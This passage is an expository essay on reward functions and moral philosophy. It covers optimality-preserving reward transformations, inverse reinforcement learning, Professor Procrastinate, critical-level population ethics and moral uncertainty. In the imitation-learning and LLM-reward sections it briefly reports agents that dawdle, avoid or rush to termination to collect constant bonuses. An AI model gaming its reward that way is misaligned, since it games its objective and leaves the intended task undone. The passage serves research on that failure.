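No combination of shaping and positive scaling turns the original rewards into these. The two wrong acts both have an advantage of −8 in the original table, and shaping and scaling would keep their advantages equal, but here they are −1 and −96. For this task, rewards have the same optimal policies as the original exactly when finishing earns more than abandoning, and the reward for beginning plus 0.9 times the reward for finishing exceeds the reward for declining.

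The words "and only then" in the definition ensure that tied options stay tied. Suppose two paths lead down to the valley and the guide may take either. If a new reward adds 0.1 for the western path, taking that path is still optimal, but the eastern path, which was permitted, becomes wrong. The definition excludes this change. Two principles written as rewards therefore make the same actions right, wrong and permitted in every state of an environment exactly when the rewards differ by an optimality-preserving transformation.

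In exchange for this generality, the result holds for only one environment at a time. For example, the welfare principle and the desertion principle differ only in whether leaving the walker at the hut earns 2 or −5. They belong to the same class in fair weather but to different classes in the storm.

### An agent who will not finish

A smaller change shows that rewards in the class can give suboptimal plans different values. If the reward for abandoning the job drops from 2 to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the condition still holds with Ψ at 9 for the start and 10 for the begun job. The optimal policy and the value of each situation are therefore unchanged, but plans that abandon the job are worth less.

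| Plan | Return if abandoning earns 2 | Return if abandoning earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| begin and finish | 9 | 9 |
| begin and abandon | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| decline | 1 | 1 |

Beginning and then abandoning was second best and is now worst. This happens whenever the reward for abandoning is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The change may matter a good deal, but only to an agent that will not finish the job.

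Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described such an agent in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although he could. If he declines, the editor will find a less qualified reviewer who will write one. The worst of the three outcomes is that he accepts and doesn't write the review. The question is whether he should accept.

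Actualists, among them Jackson and Pargetter, compare what would happen if he accepted with what would happen if he declined, and conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists reply that he can accept and write, and that he ought to accept because it is the first step of the best course open to him. Jackson and Pargetter agree that he ought to accept and write, taken as a single option, but deny that this implies he ought to accept.

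The notation in the papers on reward functions closely fits the dispute about the professor, though the papers do not discuss him. Accepting corresponds to beginning the job, and failing to write corresponds to abandoning it, which earns a reward of 0.5. A possibilist evaluates accepting by Q*, which assumes the best conduct afterwards, and gets 9. An actualist uses the Q-function of the policy the professor will actually follow, and gets 0.45. Declining is worth 1 on either view, so the possibilist tells him to accept and the actualist tells him to decline. If abandoning earns 2 instead, the actualist's value for accepting rises to 1.8, and both tell him to accept.

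If possibilists are right about the professor, then two principles with the same optimal policies give the same verdicts. If actualists are right, the verdicts may differ, because the reward attached to a wrong act that an ideal agent would never perform can decide what a real agent ought to do now.

The same holds when the professor is merely unreliable. If *q* is the chance that he will finish, accepting is worth 0.9 × [10q + 0.5(1 − q)], which exceeds 1 when *q* is above about 6.4 per cent. With the desertion principle's −5 in place of 0.5, *q* must be above about 41 per cent, and with the original 2 he should accept even if he is certain to fail. So if people reason about their own future conduct as actualists do, the reward for abandoning a task determines how confident they must be of finishing it before they take it on.

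Potential-based shaping is safe on both views because it shifts the returns of good and bad policies equally. If the state in which the professor has accepted is given a potential of 5, accepting and then failing to write is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 5) = 0.45.

An actualist can also treat the professor's later self as part of the environment, so that finishing is not an available action once the job has begun. The optimal policy is then to decline if abandoning earns 0.5 and to accept if it earns 2. The ordinary definition of an optimal policy is closer to possibilism, because it treats every policy as available to the agent. Designers who want an agent to allow for its own failings have to include them in the description of what it can do.

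Both answers have a drawback. Under actualism, the professor's bad habits release him from a duty that a more conscientious colleague would have. If he follows the possibilist's advice, he brings about the worst result, so an editor who knew him well would hope that he ignored it. But a possibilist can still accept the conditional advice "if you are not going to write it, decline", which is right if abandoning earns 0.5 and wrong if it earns 2. Anyone who gives such advice needs to rank the ways of falling short, so the difference between the two rewards matters to them.

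### Rewards that rank every policy alike

Skalse and colleagues left to future work the question of which rewards rank all policies alike. They noted that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions order all policies alike in an environment if and only if they differ by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over results, in any combination. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed discount factor, fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can reach every state. Skalse adds that the starting-state probabilities don't affect whether two rewards order policies alike.

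Redistribution over results moves reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if a river crossing succeeds half the time, rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure have the same average as a reward of 5 for either result. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a result that cannot occur.

The proof rests on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. For each transition, multiply its reward by the number of times a policy can be expected to make it, with later times discounted, and add up the results. In the two-step task, let *x* be the chance that a policy declines the job and *y* the chance that it begins and then abandons it. Its expected return is

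9 − 8x − 7.2y.

A policy loses 8 whenever it declines and 7.2 whenever it begins and abandons. Multiplying both losses by the same positive number, or adding a constant to the whole expression, doesn't change the order of policies, but changing the ratio between the losses does. Lowering the reward for abandoning to 0.5 raises the loss from abandoning to 8.55, and this alone changes the ratio.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same is true in general: if two rewards order all policies alike, their expected returns differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. Scaling the reward produces the multiple, and shaping produces the constant. Skalse accounts for the remaining changes, which affect no policy's expected return, by counting dimensions. With three states and two actions, a reward table has 18 entries, and there are 14 independent ways to change them without affecting any policy's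 expected return. Redistribution accounts for 12 of these, and shaping with an average potential of zero over the starting states accounts for the other 2, so there is no further kind of change.

The result also covers policies that involve chance, which makes it stricter than a result about policies without chance. For example, a guide who sets out on one day in ten, chosen at random, and always finishes has an expected return of 1.8, and so does a guide who always sets out and always leaves the walker at the hut. If the reward for leaving her at the hut rises from 2 to 3, the second guide's return becomes 2.7 and he is better than the first. The three plans without chance keep the same order: finishing, abandoning, declining. Someone who wanted to rank only those plans would therefore regard the two rewards as equivalent. But unreliable people resemble these guides, and a principle for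 assessing them has to specify how much reliability at one stage makes up for a lack of it at another.

Skalse also proves that a reward function cannot merely refine the ranking given by another. If two rewards order policies differently and neither treats all policies as equally good, then some policy is strictly better than another under one reward and strictly worse under the other. In the example with the guides, raising the reward for abandonment to 3 breaks a tie but also reverses another preference. A guide who sets out on 15 days in 100 and always finishes has a return of 2.2, which is more than 1.8 and less than 2.7.

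This is awkward for a principle such as "do what is best for the walker, and break ties by disturbing fewer animals". A single reward function can give animals a very small weight to break ties. But if the resulting ranking differs from the ranking by the walker's welfare, it must also place some policy that is slightly worse for her above a better one. Considering only finitely many policies could avoid the problem, as it does with the guides' three plans.

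Skalse uses a family of distances, the STARC metrics, to measure how much two reward functions disagree about policies. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies alike. If it is small, switching to a policy that is at least as good under one reward can lower the expected return under the other by only a small fraction of the gap between the other reward's best and worst policies. If it is large, some such switch lowers the expected return by a large fraction of that gap.

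The two-step task is small enough to work out the worst switch directly. Under the original reward the best policy is worth 9 and the worst 1, a gap of 8. For the version in which abandoning earns 0.5, the worst case is a professor with a 6.4 per cent chance of finishing, for whom accepting and declining are equally good. If abandoning earns 2, accepting is worth about 2.26, so he loses 1.26 by declining, or 16 per cent of the gap. For the desertion principle, the worst case is a guide with a 41 per cent chance of finishing, who loses about 3.73 by staying at home, or 47 per cent of the gap. The desertion principle is much further from the welfare principle than the version with 0.5 is, though an ideal guide would behave identically under all three.

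If two rewards order all policies alike, an actualist reaches the same verdicts under both in every state, whatever the agent will do later. This is because shaping and redistribution leave the advantages under every policy unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same number. An actualist can also reach the same verdicts under rewards that order policies differently. For example, raising the reward for abandonment from 2 to 3 changes the order of policies, but the professor should accept either way.

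In another respect the condition is too weak for the ranking test, which compares situations as well as acts. The potential of 5 leaves the order of policies unchanged but makes having begun worse than being at the start, when before it was better. So two principles can rank conduct identically and still give opposite answers about which of two people is in the better moral position.

### What an observer could learn from conduct and judgments

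An observer may or may not be able to tell that two people hold different principles of this kind. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues asked what it could achieve at best with several kinds of evidence. The table gives their results for five kinds and the implications for two changes already described: lowering the reward for abandonment from 2 to 0.5, and adding a potential of 5 for having begun.

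| Evidence | Changes of reward that it cannot detect | Detects 2 lowered to 0.5? | Detects the potential of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All optimal acts in every state | any optimality-preserving transformation | no | no |
| How often a noisy agent takes each act in each state | shaping; redistribution over results | yes | no |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | shaping with one potential for all starting states; changes to unreachable transitions | yes | no |
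| Noisy comparisons of fragments | changes to impossible transitions | yes | yes |
| Comparisons of lotteries over whole courses of events | as for whole courses, and positive scaling | yes | no |

Optimal behaviour is the least informative of the five, and even the first row assumes that the observer learns all the optimal acts. If a guide always takes the western path, the observer can't tell whether the eastern one is worse or just as good. Skalse proves that when a model of optimal behaviour sometimes leaves out tied acts, the observer cannot recover even the full set of optimal policies.

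Watching a guide's behavior also reveals less than knowing his policy. If it is best to stay at home, a guide who always acts optimally never shows what he thinks he should do at the hut. The rewards in situations he avoids can vary widely, as long as they do not make those situations worth entering.

An agent's mistakes can reveal some of what its optimal behaviour leaves unknown about the reward. The usual model of a noisy agent, Boltzmann rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA*), where A* is the action's advantage and β is higher for more careful agents. With β at 0.25, an agent who has begun the job abandons it about 11.9 per cent of the time if abandoning earns 2, and about 8.5 per cent of the time if it earns 0.5. An observer who knew β and saw enough cases could work out the advantage of every action. The observer still couldn't detect shaping or redistribution,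 but neither affects the order of policies, so noisy behaviour is enough to determine that order. Skalse shows that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to determine it only when there is one state and two actions.

In a second common model, called maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This model leaves exactly the same changes hidden.

Comparisons of whole courses of events work similarly. Skalse and colleagues assume that a judge is more likely to choose the course with the higher return, and that the odds depend on the difference between the two returns. With β at 1, the judge prefers beginning and abandoning to declining about 69 per cent of the time if abandoning earns 2, and about 37 per cent if it earns 0.5. The potential of 5 does not affect these percentages, because every course starts in the same state and the credit for beginning is cancelled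 by the end.

Fragments are different because they can stop halfway. An observer can ask whether a fragment in which the guide has just set out is better than one in which nothing has happened yet. Under the original reward both fragments are worth 0, so the judge is equally likely to choose either. With the potential of 5, setting out is worth 4.5 and the judge chooses it almost 99 per cent of the time. Questions like this could separate the plain welfare principle from the view that a guide deserves credit for setting out and then owes the walker something.

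Real judges, though, probably would not answer the question as the model requires. A person asked whether it is good that the guide has set out will naturally think about what he is likely to do next, so her answer will concern more than the fragment. Judgments based on regret, which compare what was done with what could have been done, require a separate model.

Noise is unnecessary if the judge can compare lotteries. If she is indifferent between an abandoned job and a lottery with a 10% chance of a finished job and a 90% chance of a declined one, then abandonment lies a tenth of the way from declining to finishing. This matches the original returns of 1.8 for abandoning, 1 for declining and 9 for finishing. Such preferences determine the order of all policies, though not the unit in which she measures reward. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses the same reasoning to derive a scale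 of utility from choices between lotteries.

A judge who always picks the better of two fragments reveals only their order. If he sometimes errs, as in the Boltzmann model, the pattern of his errors also reveals how far apart they are. When actions have uncertain results, the order is sometimes not enough to identify even the optimal policy. Suppose three results have rewards of 10, 2 and 0 on one principle and 10, 9 and 0 on another, and the guide can either settle for the middle result or take an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on both principles, so he should take it on the first and refuse it on the second, although both rank the results alike. Moral convictions may often be too firm to produce such errors. Someone who never hesitates to condemn a betrayal provides no error rate from which to calculate how bad she thinks it is.

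### When the observer has the wrong model

All these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the person's behavior or judgments depend on her reward function. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic, since data sets are finite and human demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisy in exactly the way the models require.

Skalse and Abate examined what happens when the observer's model of behaviour is wrong. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and is mistaken only about how careful the agent is, the inferred reward still orders all policies correctly. The observer can identify the optimal policies despite a wider range of mistakes, as long as the agent takes every act some of the time and takes the optimal acts most often, however its errors are distributed. But the observer may then rank the wrong acts incorrectly. For example, if the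 agent often makes a serious mistake because it is tempting, the observer would underestimate how serious the agent considers it.

Inference that assumes the agent behaves optimally is not robust to any such errors in the model. Skalse and Abate also find that an incorrect discount factor or incorrect transition probabilities can make the inference fail under all the standard models. The same problem arises when people have to apply a principle in new circumstances.

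Professor Procrastinate would mislead an observer who relied on Boltzmann rationality. In that model, an agent makes mistakes at every step but evaluates each option by Q*, as if it would make none afterwards. Suppose the professor knows that he procrastinates, follows the actualist's advice and declines nine invitations in ten. He may believe that writing a review is far better than declining, and that accepting but not writing it is worse than either. The observer, who takes the most frequent act to be the optimal one, will infer that the professor thinks declining is better than accepting and writing the review.

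## Adding a constant when a task can end or a population can grow

Adding the same number to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if every course of events contains the same number of rewards, or if they all go on forever. But if a choice affects how many rewards there are to add up, the added constant can change which policy is best.

### Tasks that never end and tasks that do

Suppose a designer adds a number *c*, which may be negative, to the reward of every step. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, this constant shift is a special case of potential-based shaping. Give every state the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ). The bonus for each step is then

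γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c,

and the theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same. Adding up the constants leads to the same conclusion, since c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) for every course of events. With γ at 0.9, taking 10 off every step lowers every return by 100, whatever the agent does.

Unlike the potential of 5 for having begun the job, a constant potential also preserves the ranking of situations, because it changes all their values by the same amount.

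The argument fails when a task can end, because a terminal state needs a potential of zero and −c/(1 − γ) is not zero. A course of N steps collects the constant only N times, which adds

c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

to its return. This amount depends on N. If γ is 1, it is simply cN. Taking 10 off every step of the two-step task has the following effect.

| Plan | Steps | Original return | Effect of the constant | New return |
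|---|---|---|---|---|
| decline | 1 | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| begin and finish | 2 | 9 | −19 | −10 |
| begin and abandon | 2 | 1.8 | −19 | −17.2 |

Declining is now the best plan. But once the job has begun, finishing it is still worth 8 more than abandoning it, because both take one more step. The constant affects only choices between courses of action that take different numbers of steps.

A smaller constant may leave the optimal policy unchanged but still matter to an agent that makes mistakes. Beginning and finishing remains best as long as *c* is above about −8.9. But subtracting 1 from the reward at every step makes declining worth 0 and beginning and then abandoning worth −0.1. An actualist who told Professor Procrastinate to accept the review when abandoning earned 2 would now tell him to decline. Any constant other than zero changes the order of policies in this task, because it changes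 what a policy loses by declining (8 + 0.9*c*) but not what it loses by abandoning (7.2).

Adding a positive constant to every reward favours longer courses of action. Under the desertion principle, the storm made staying at home (worth 1) better than setting out and taking the walker on (worth −0.9). If every step earns 3 more, staying at home is worth 4 and setting out is worth 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. Setting out is now better, but only because it takes two steps and so earns the constant twice.

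A designer can still safely lower the reward of every ordinary step by lowering the reward of the final step by a suitably larger amount. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, work out what happens if every nonterminal potential rises by *k* and the terminal potential stays at zero. The reward of each ordinary step falls by k(1 − γ), and the reward of the final step falls by *k*. To take 10 off each ordinary step with γ at 0.9, *k* must be 100. Declining is then worth 1 − 100 = −99, and beginning and finishing is worth −10 + 0.9 × (10 − 100) = −91, so finishing is better by 8, as it was originally. Continuing to subtract 10 at every step forever after the task ends has exactly the same effect.

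### Imitators that dawdled or gave up

Researchers ran into this bias in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. In the adversarial version, a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps with a higher D. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that, of the two common formulas for this reward, −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive. Because the terminal state implicitly had a reward of zero, agents had a reason to avoid it under the first formula and to reach it quickly under the second, whatever the demonstrations showed.

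Their example has three places, a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and on to the goal. A dawdling agent goes back from the middle to the start once before continuing to the goal. The step from the start to the middle makes up half of each agent's steps, so its D is 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the dawdler's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D for that step is 0. With the positive formula and base-10 logarithms, the rewards for these three steps are about 0.3, 0.48 and 0. If γ is 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the dawdler's about 1.06. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate that the expert's route would be better only if the reward for the step from the start to the middle were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal.

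They also tried an untrained discriminator that gave every step a D of 0.5. This made the reward the same positive number at every step, which in an endless task would make all policies equally good. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must keep going without falling, an agent trained on this reward reached about a third of the expert's score. Without seeing any demonstrations, it did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions. Success with the positive formula was therefore weak evidence that an agent had learned anything from the expert. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, where every step carried a penalty, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

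Another method, AIRL, uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most of the rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. To fix this, they also learned a reward for the terminal state and counted it as if the agent stayed there forever. Adding a constant to all the rewards, including that one, then shifts every return by the same amount, as it would in a task that never ends.

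Researchers still have to guard against this bias. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improve a large robot-control model with a reward learned from demonstrations. They use the shaping theorem to argue that this reward has the same optimal policy as the true one. In an appendix, they warn that if learned rewards are positive and success ends the task, agents may stay alive to collect reward and never finish. They describe a remedy, which is to cap the reward and subtract the cap at every step so that the reward is always negative. Designers use this constant shift because it can change which policy is optimal. It suits a robot that should finish a job quickly but would be a poor choice for Hopper.

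Reward functions written by language models can have the same fault. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, observe that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of a task. Their automatic check gives a warning if the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. They treat this as a rule of thumb, since a high reward without success does not prove that the agent is exploiting the bonus.

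*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a related error in agents that learn which future states their actions lead to. When a crash ends a run, a method that uses only the relative frequency of the futures it has observed leaves out how much of the future the crash removed, so its estimates are too high. The correction accounts for the missing amount, using only a signal that a failure has happened.

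### One more person

In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, each person corresponds to a step. Total utilitarianism, also called classical utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. This assumes that amounts of welfare can be compared between people. If the population is fixed at *n* people, subtracting 5 from everyone's welfare lowers the total by 5*n* in every outcome, so the ranking stays the same.

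If one option adds a person, subtracting the same amount from each person's welfare can change which option has the higher total. Two people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 20, and adding a third person at 3 raises it to 23. After subtracting 5 from each person, the total is 10 without the third person and 8 with her. The ranking reverses whenever the added person's original welfare is between 0 and 5.

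Subtracting 5 from every level on the scale changes no verdicts if the level at which adding a person is neither good nor bad also drops by 5. Keeping that level at zero gives a different moral view, on which a life must be above 5 on the old scale for adding it to make the world better.

This view is critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 5. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) assign zero welfare to a neutral life, one that is as good as a life with no experiences. The critical level is the welfare at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, leaves the outcome equally good. To find the value of an outcome, one subtracts the critical level from each person's welfare and adds the results. Total utilitarianism is the case where the critical level is zero.

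In an example from Derek Parfit, a parent can spend her resources on her disabled child or on having a second child. Her own welfare is 6 either way. If she helps the first child, that child's welfare is 5. If she has a second child, the first child's welfare is 0 and the second's is 6. The totals are 11 and 12, so total utilitarianism favours having the second child, which many people find wrong. Subtracting a critical level above 1 from each person's welfare reverses the ranking, because having the second child adds a person. With a critical level of 2, the values are 7 for helping the first child and 6 for having the second.

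Adding a constant to everyone's welfare doesn't change how average utilitarianism ranks outcomes, because the theory ranks them by average welfare. Subtracting 5 from everyone lowers every average by 5, however many people there are. But the theory makes the parent's choice depend on people she cannot affect. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, helping the first child gives the higher average if Euclid's welfare was 4, but having the second child does if it was −10. They find it attractive to require that the welfare of unaffected people, and even whether they ever lived, should make no difference. Given their basic axioms, they prove that only critical-level principles satisfy this requirement, including versions that first transform welfare, for example to give extra weight to the badly off. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) had already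 derived such principles from a similar axiom about the dead, and found that their approach also rules out discounting later people's welfare.

The main reason to set a critical level above zero is to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Under total utilitarianism, enough people with lives barely worth living are better than any given population of very happy people. For example, ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, while 1,001 people at 1 have a total of 1,001. With a critical level of 5, the totals become 950 and −4,004.

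A positive critical level leads to another unwelcome result, the sadistic conclusion. With the level at 5, one person at −10, whose life is worse than no experience at all, counts for −15. Four people at 1, whose lives are worth living, count for −16, so the outcome with the one miserable life ranks higher. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no principle can simultaneously satisfy their basic axioms, ignore the welfare of unaffected people, never favour adding lives not worth living, and avoid both conclusions, but they still defend positive critical levels.

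### A single neutral level or a range

Many people would prefer not to choose a critical level. They care about making people happy but have no view on whether there should be more happy people. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and says he shares it. It has large practical consequences. When safer roads save lives, many of the survivors later have descendants, whose combined welfare is generally much greater than that of the people saved. Economists leave these descendants out when they calculate the value of road safety, and Broome thinks only the intuition of neutrality could justify this.

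He argues, however, that neutrality cannot mean that adding a person leaves the world equally good at a range of levels. Suppose adding a third person at 3 and adding her at 4 were each exactly as good as not adding her. Then the two additions would be equally good. But the world in which she is at 4 is better for her and equally good for everyone else, so it is better. A given starting population therefore has at most one neutral level, and adding a person above it makes the world better. *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics* summarises Broome's view in *Weighing Lives* as a version of utilitarianism with a positive but vague neutral level.

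Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, tries to keep the neutral range by dropping the assumption of equal goodness. He proposes that a world with an extra person in the neutral range is incommensurate with the world without her, meaning that it is neither better, worse, nor equally good. One way to apply this to the example is to call an outcome better only if it has the higher value at every critical level from 0 to 5. Adding the third person at 3 then makes the world neither better nor worse, because it raises the value at critical level 0 (from 20 to 23) and lowers it at critical level 5 (from 10 to 8).

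Broome's most serious objection, as Rabinowicz reports it, is that this kind of neutrality is greedy, because it can cancel out real losses. Suppose that adding the third person also lowers one of the others from 10 to 9. The values are then 22 against 20 at a critical level of 0 and 7 against 10 at a critical level of 5, so the outcomes are still incommensurate. Yet one person is worse off, and adding the third was supposed to be neutral. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show that when a theory has more than one critical level, those levels must form an interval under some plausible conditions. No single reward function can reproduce such a theory, since expected returns always make one policy better than another or the two equally good.

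### Whether anything is good apart from being better

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that goodness does not come in absolute amounts, even though the position of zero can change a verdict. He holds that every statement about goodness means the same as some statement that uses only its comparative, betterness. When we say it is a good thing that someone remembered the corkscrew, for example, we mean that it would have been worse if she had forgotten it. Width is not reducible to its comparative in this way, because saying that an electron has no width means more than saying that nothing is narrower.

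Calling a life good may mean that it is better for the person to go on living than to die now, or that a world where someone lives this life is better than a world where nobody does. A ranking of lives from worst to best would not show which ones are good in the second sense, because that requires comparing worlds. But this is still a comparison, so in Broome's view, someone who knew which of any two things was better would know all there is to know about goodness.

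The two-step task supports his view. Suppose we know a person's rewards except for a constant that she may have added to every step. We can't work out the constant from her comparisons of courses of equal length, because finishing is better than abandoning by 8 whatever the constant is. But we can work it out from her complete ranking of policies, because each constant produces a different ranking. Similarly, we can work out the critical level from all the comparisons between outcomes with different numbers of people, but not from comparisons between outcomes with equal numbers, because the level affects which outcome is better only when the numbers differ.

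Broome thinks philosophers who looked for absolute goodness have misunderstood death. Dying at 82 is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84, and he considers it almost empty to ask further whether dying at 82 is terrible. Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for us because we do not experience it. Broome replies with the example of a lottery winner who never learns of his prize because of a computer fault. The fault causes him no unpleasant experience, but it is bad for him because it deprives him of pleasure. Death is bad in the same way, because it makes a life less good than it would have been.

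This kind of harm is a difference in value between two possible lives, so subtracting 5 from the value of every whole life leaves it unchanged, but subtracting 5 from the value of every year changes it if the lives differ in length. Someone who dies at 82 instead of 84 loses two years, so the subtraction reduces the loss by 10. If those years were worth 3 each, death goes from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 4. People who disagree about how good an ordinary year must be to be worth having therefore also disagree about when death is a harm.

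Several moral ideas seem to need a zero that comparisons do not supply. The obvious candidate is an empty life, with none of the things that make a life better or worse, such as pleasure and pain. Broome accepts that this gives welfare a natural zero that does not come from betterness. He denies that it is a zero of goodness, because we can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if a person who was unconscious all her life had never lived. If "zero goodness" just meant an empty life, that question would already have an answer.

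Some cases of harm seem to need the natural zero. Suppose a couple knowingly conceive a child whose life will contain nothing but pain. Broome can say that the world would be better without this life, but not that the child is worse off than if she had never existed, because he holds that nothing can be better or worse for someone who never exists. According to Broome, Parfit thinks that causing someone to exist can be good for her without being better for her. Presumably it can also be bad for her without being worse for her. Rabinowicz holds instead that once she exists, her existence can be worse for her than non-existence. Anyone who thinks that the child herself has a complaint needs one of these views, or another that treats her welfare as bad in itself.

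Even when the population does not change, subtracting a constant from everyone's level can change how a principle with a fixed threshold ranks policies. Suppose a principle requires that as few people as possible fall below a decent minimum of 5. One policy leaves two people at 10 and 3, and another leaves both at 6. The second policy is better by this principle because it leaves nobody below the minimum. If we subtract 5 from everyone but keep the minimum at 5, the levels become 5 and −2 under the first policy and 1 and 1 under the second. The first policy is now better, since it leaves only one person below the minimum. A total utilitarian prefers the first policy both before and after the subtraction, because its total is higher by 1 in each case.

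Principles that give more weight to the badly off can be just as sensitive to adding a constant. If we rank outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, two people at 25 and 4 have a total of 7, slightly more than the 6.93 for two people at 12. Subtracting 4 from everyone changes the ranking. The unequal outcome, now 21 and 0, has a total of 4.58, while the equal outcome, now 8 and 8, has a total of 5.66 and is therefore better.

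Broome could answer that these verdicts are comparisons between outcomes, and that we could work out the threshold or the weighting from a full list of them. This seems right, so his claim about the meaning of "good" survives. But someone who believes in a decent minimum prefers one policy because it leaves fewer people below that minimum. Her belief about the minimum explains her preferences, so two people could agree on every comparison and still fail the explanation test.

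The dispute over critical levels also depends on having a zero for lives worth living. With the critical level at 5, ten people at 100 count for 950, so 951 people at 6 are better. Whether this is another repugnant conclusion depends on how good a life at 6 is for the person who lives it, compared with a neutral life. Bykvist (2007) argues that Broome should set the neutral level for the world at the level of a life that is neutral for the person, and accept the repugnant conclusion as less bad than the sadistic one. If the neutral level for the world is higher, some lives are good for the people who live them but make the world worse. Rabinowicz finds this rather implausible, and sees strong pressure to start the neutral range exactly at zero.

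## Multiplying by a positive number when principles are combined

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Adding a constant can, because some courses of events contain more rewards than others. In the two-step task, tripling the rewards leaves beginning at 0 and raises declining to 3, finishing to 30 and abandoning to 6. Beginning and then finishing is now worth 27 at the start, against 3 for declining. Every return triples, however many steps it covers, and the terminal state's reward stays at zero. The Q-values and advantages also triple, so acts, policies and situations all keep their order.

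The multiplier has to be positive. Multiplying by zero makes all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number makes the worst policy the best. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) states the result for agents that maximise reward without the bonus for randomness that some learning methods add.

Economists have known a version of this since the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, we can give each outcome a utility such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, much as we can convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards, positive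 scaling changes the scale and potential-based shaping changes the constant.

### An agent unsure between two principles

Suppose an agent has to keep a promise or break it, and two principles seem equally likely to be right. The first assigns 3 to keeping the promise and 0 to breaking it. The second assigns 0 to keeping it and 2 to breaking it, perhaps because breaking it would help someone. An obvious way to decide is to weight each principle's numbers by the agent's credence in it (how probable the agent thinks it is), add them up for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. Keeping the promise gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and breaking it gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the agent should keep it.

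If we double the second principle's numbers, that principle on its own still favours breaking the promise. But the combined score for breaking it is now 0.5 × 4 = 2, against 1.5 for keeping it, so the agent should break it. Adding a constant doesn't change the choice. If we add 100 to both of the second principle's original numbers, keeping the promise wins by 51.5 to 51, the same margin as before.

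Doubling a principle's numbers has the same effect as doubling the odds that it is right. With the original numbers, the agent should break the promise if its credence in the second principle is above 60 per cent. Doubling that principle's numbers lowers the threshold to 43 per cent. Someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether it thought the second principle was more probable or thought that more was at stake if the principle was true.

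Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when principles are combined. Suppose each principle is a reward function for a longer task, and we shape only the second one with a potential Φ. At equal credence, the combined reward changes by half of γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is itself potential-based shaping with the potential Φ/2. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for agents with several uncombined objectives. Shaping does not alter the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. Rescaling one objective doesn't change which policies are on the front either, but it does change which of them a weighted sum picks.

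### Giving each theory an equal say

If a moral theory provides only a ranking of options and lotteries, the scale of its numbers is arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging numbers from different theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

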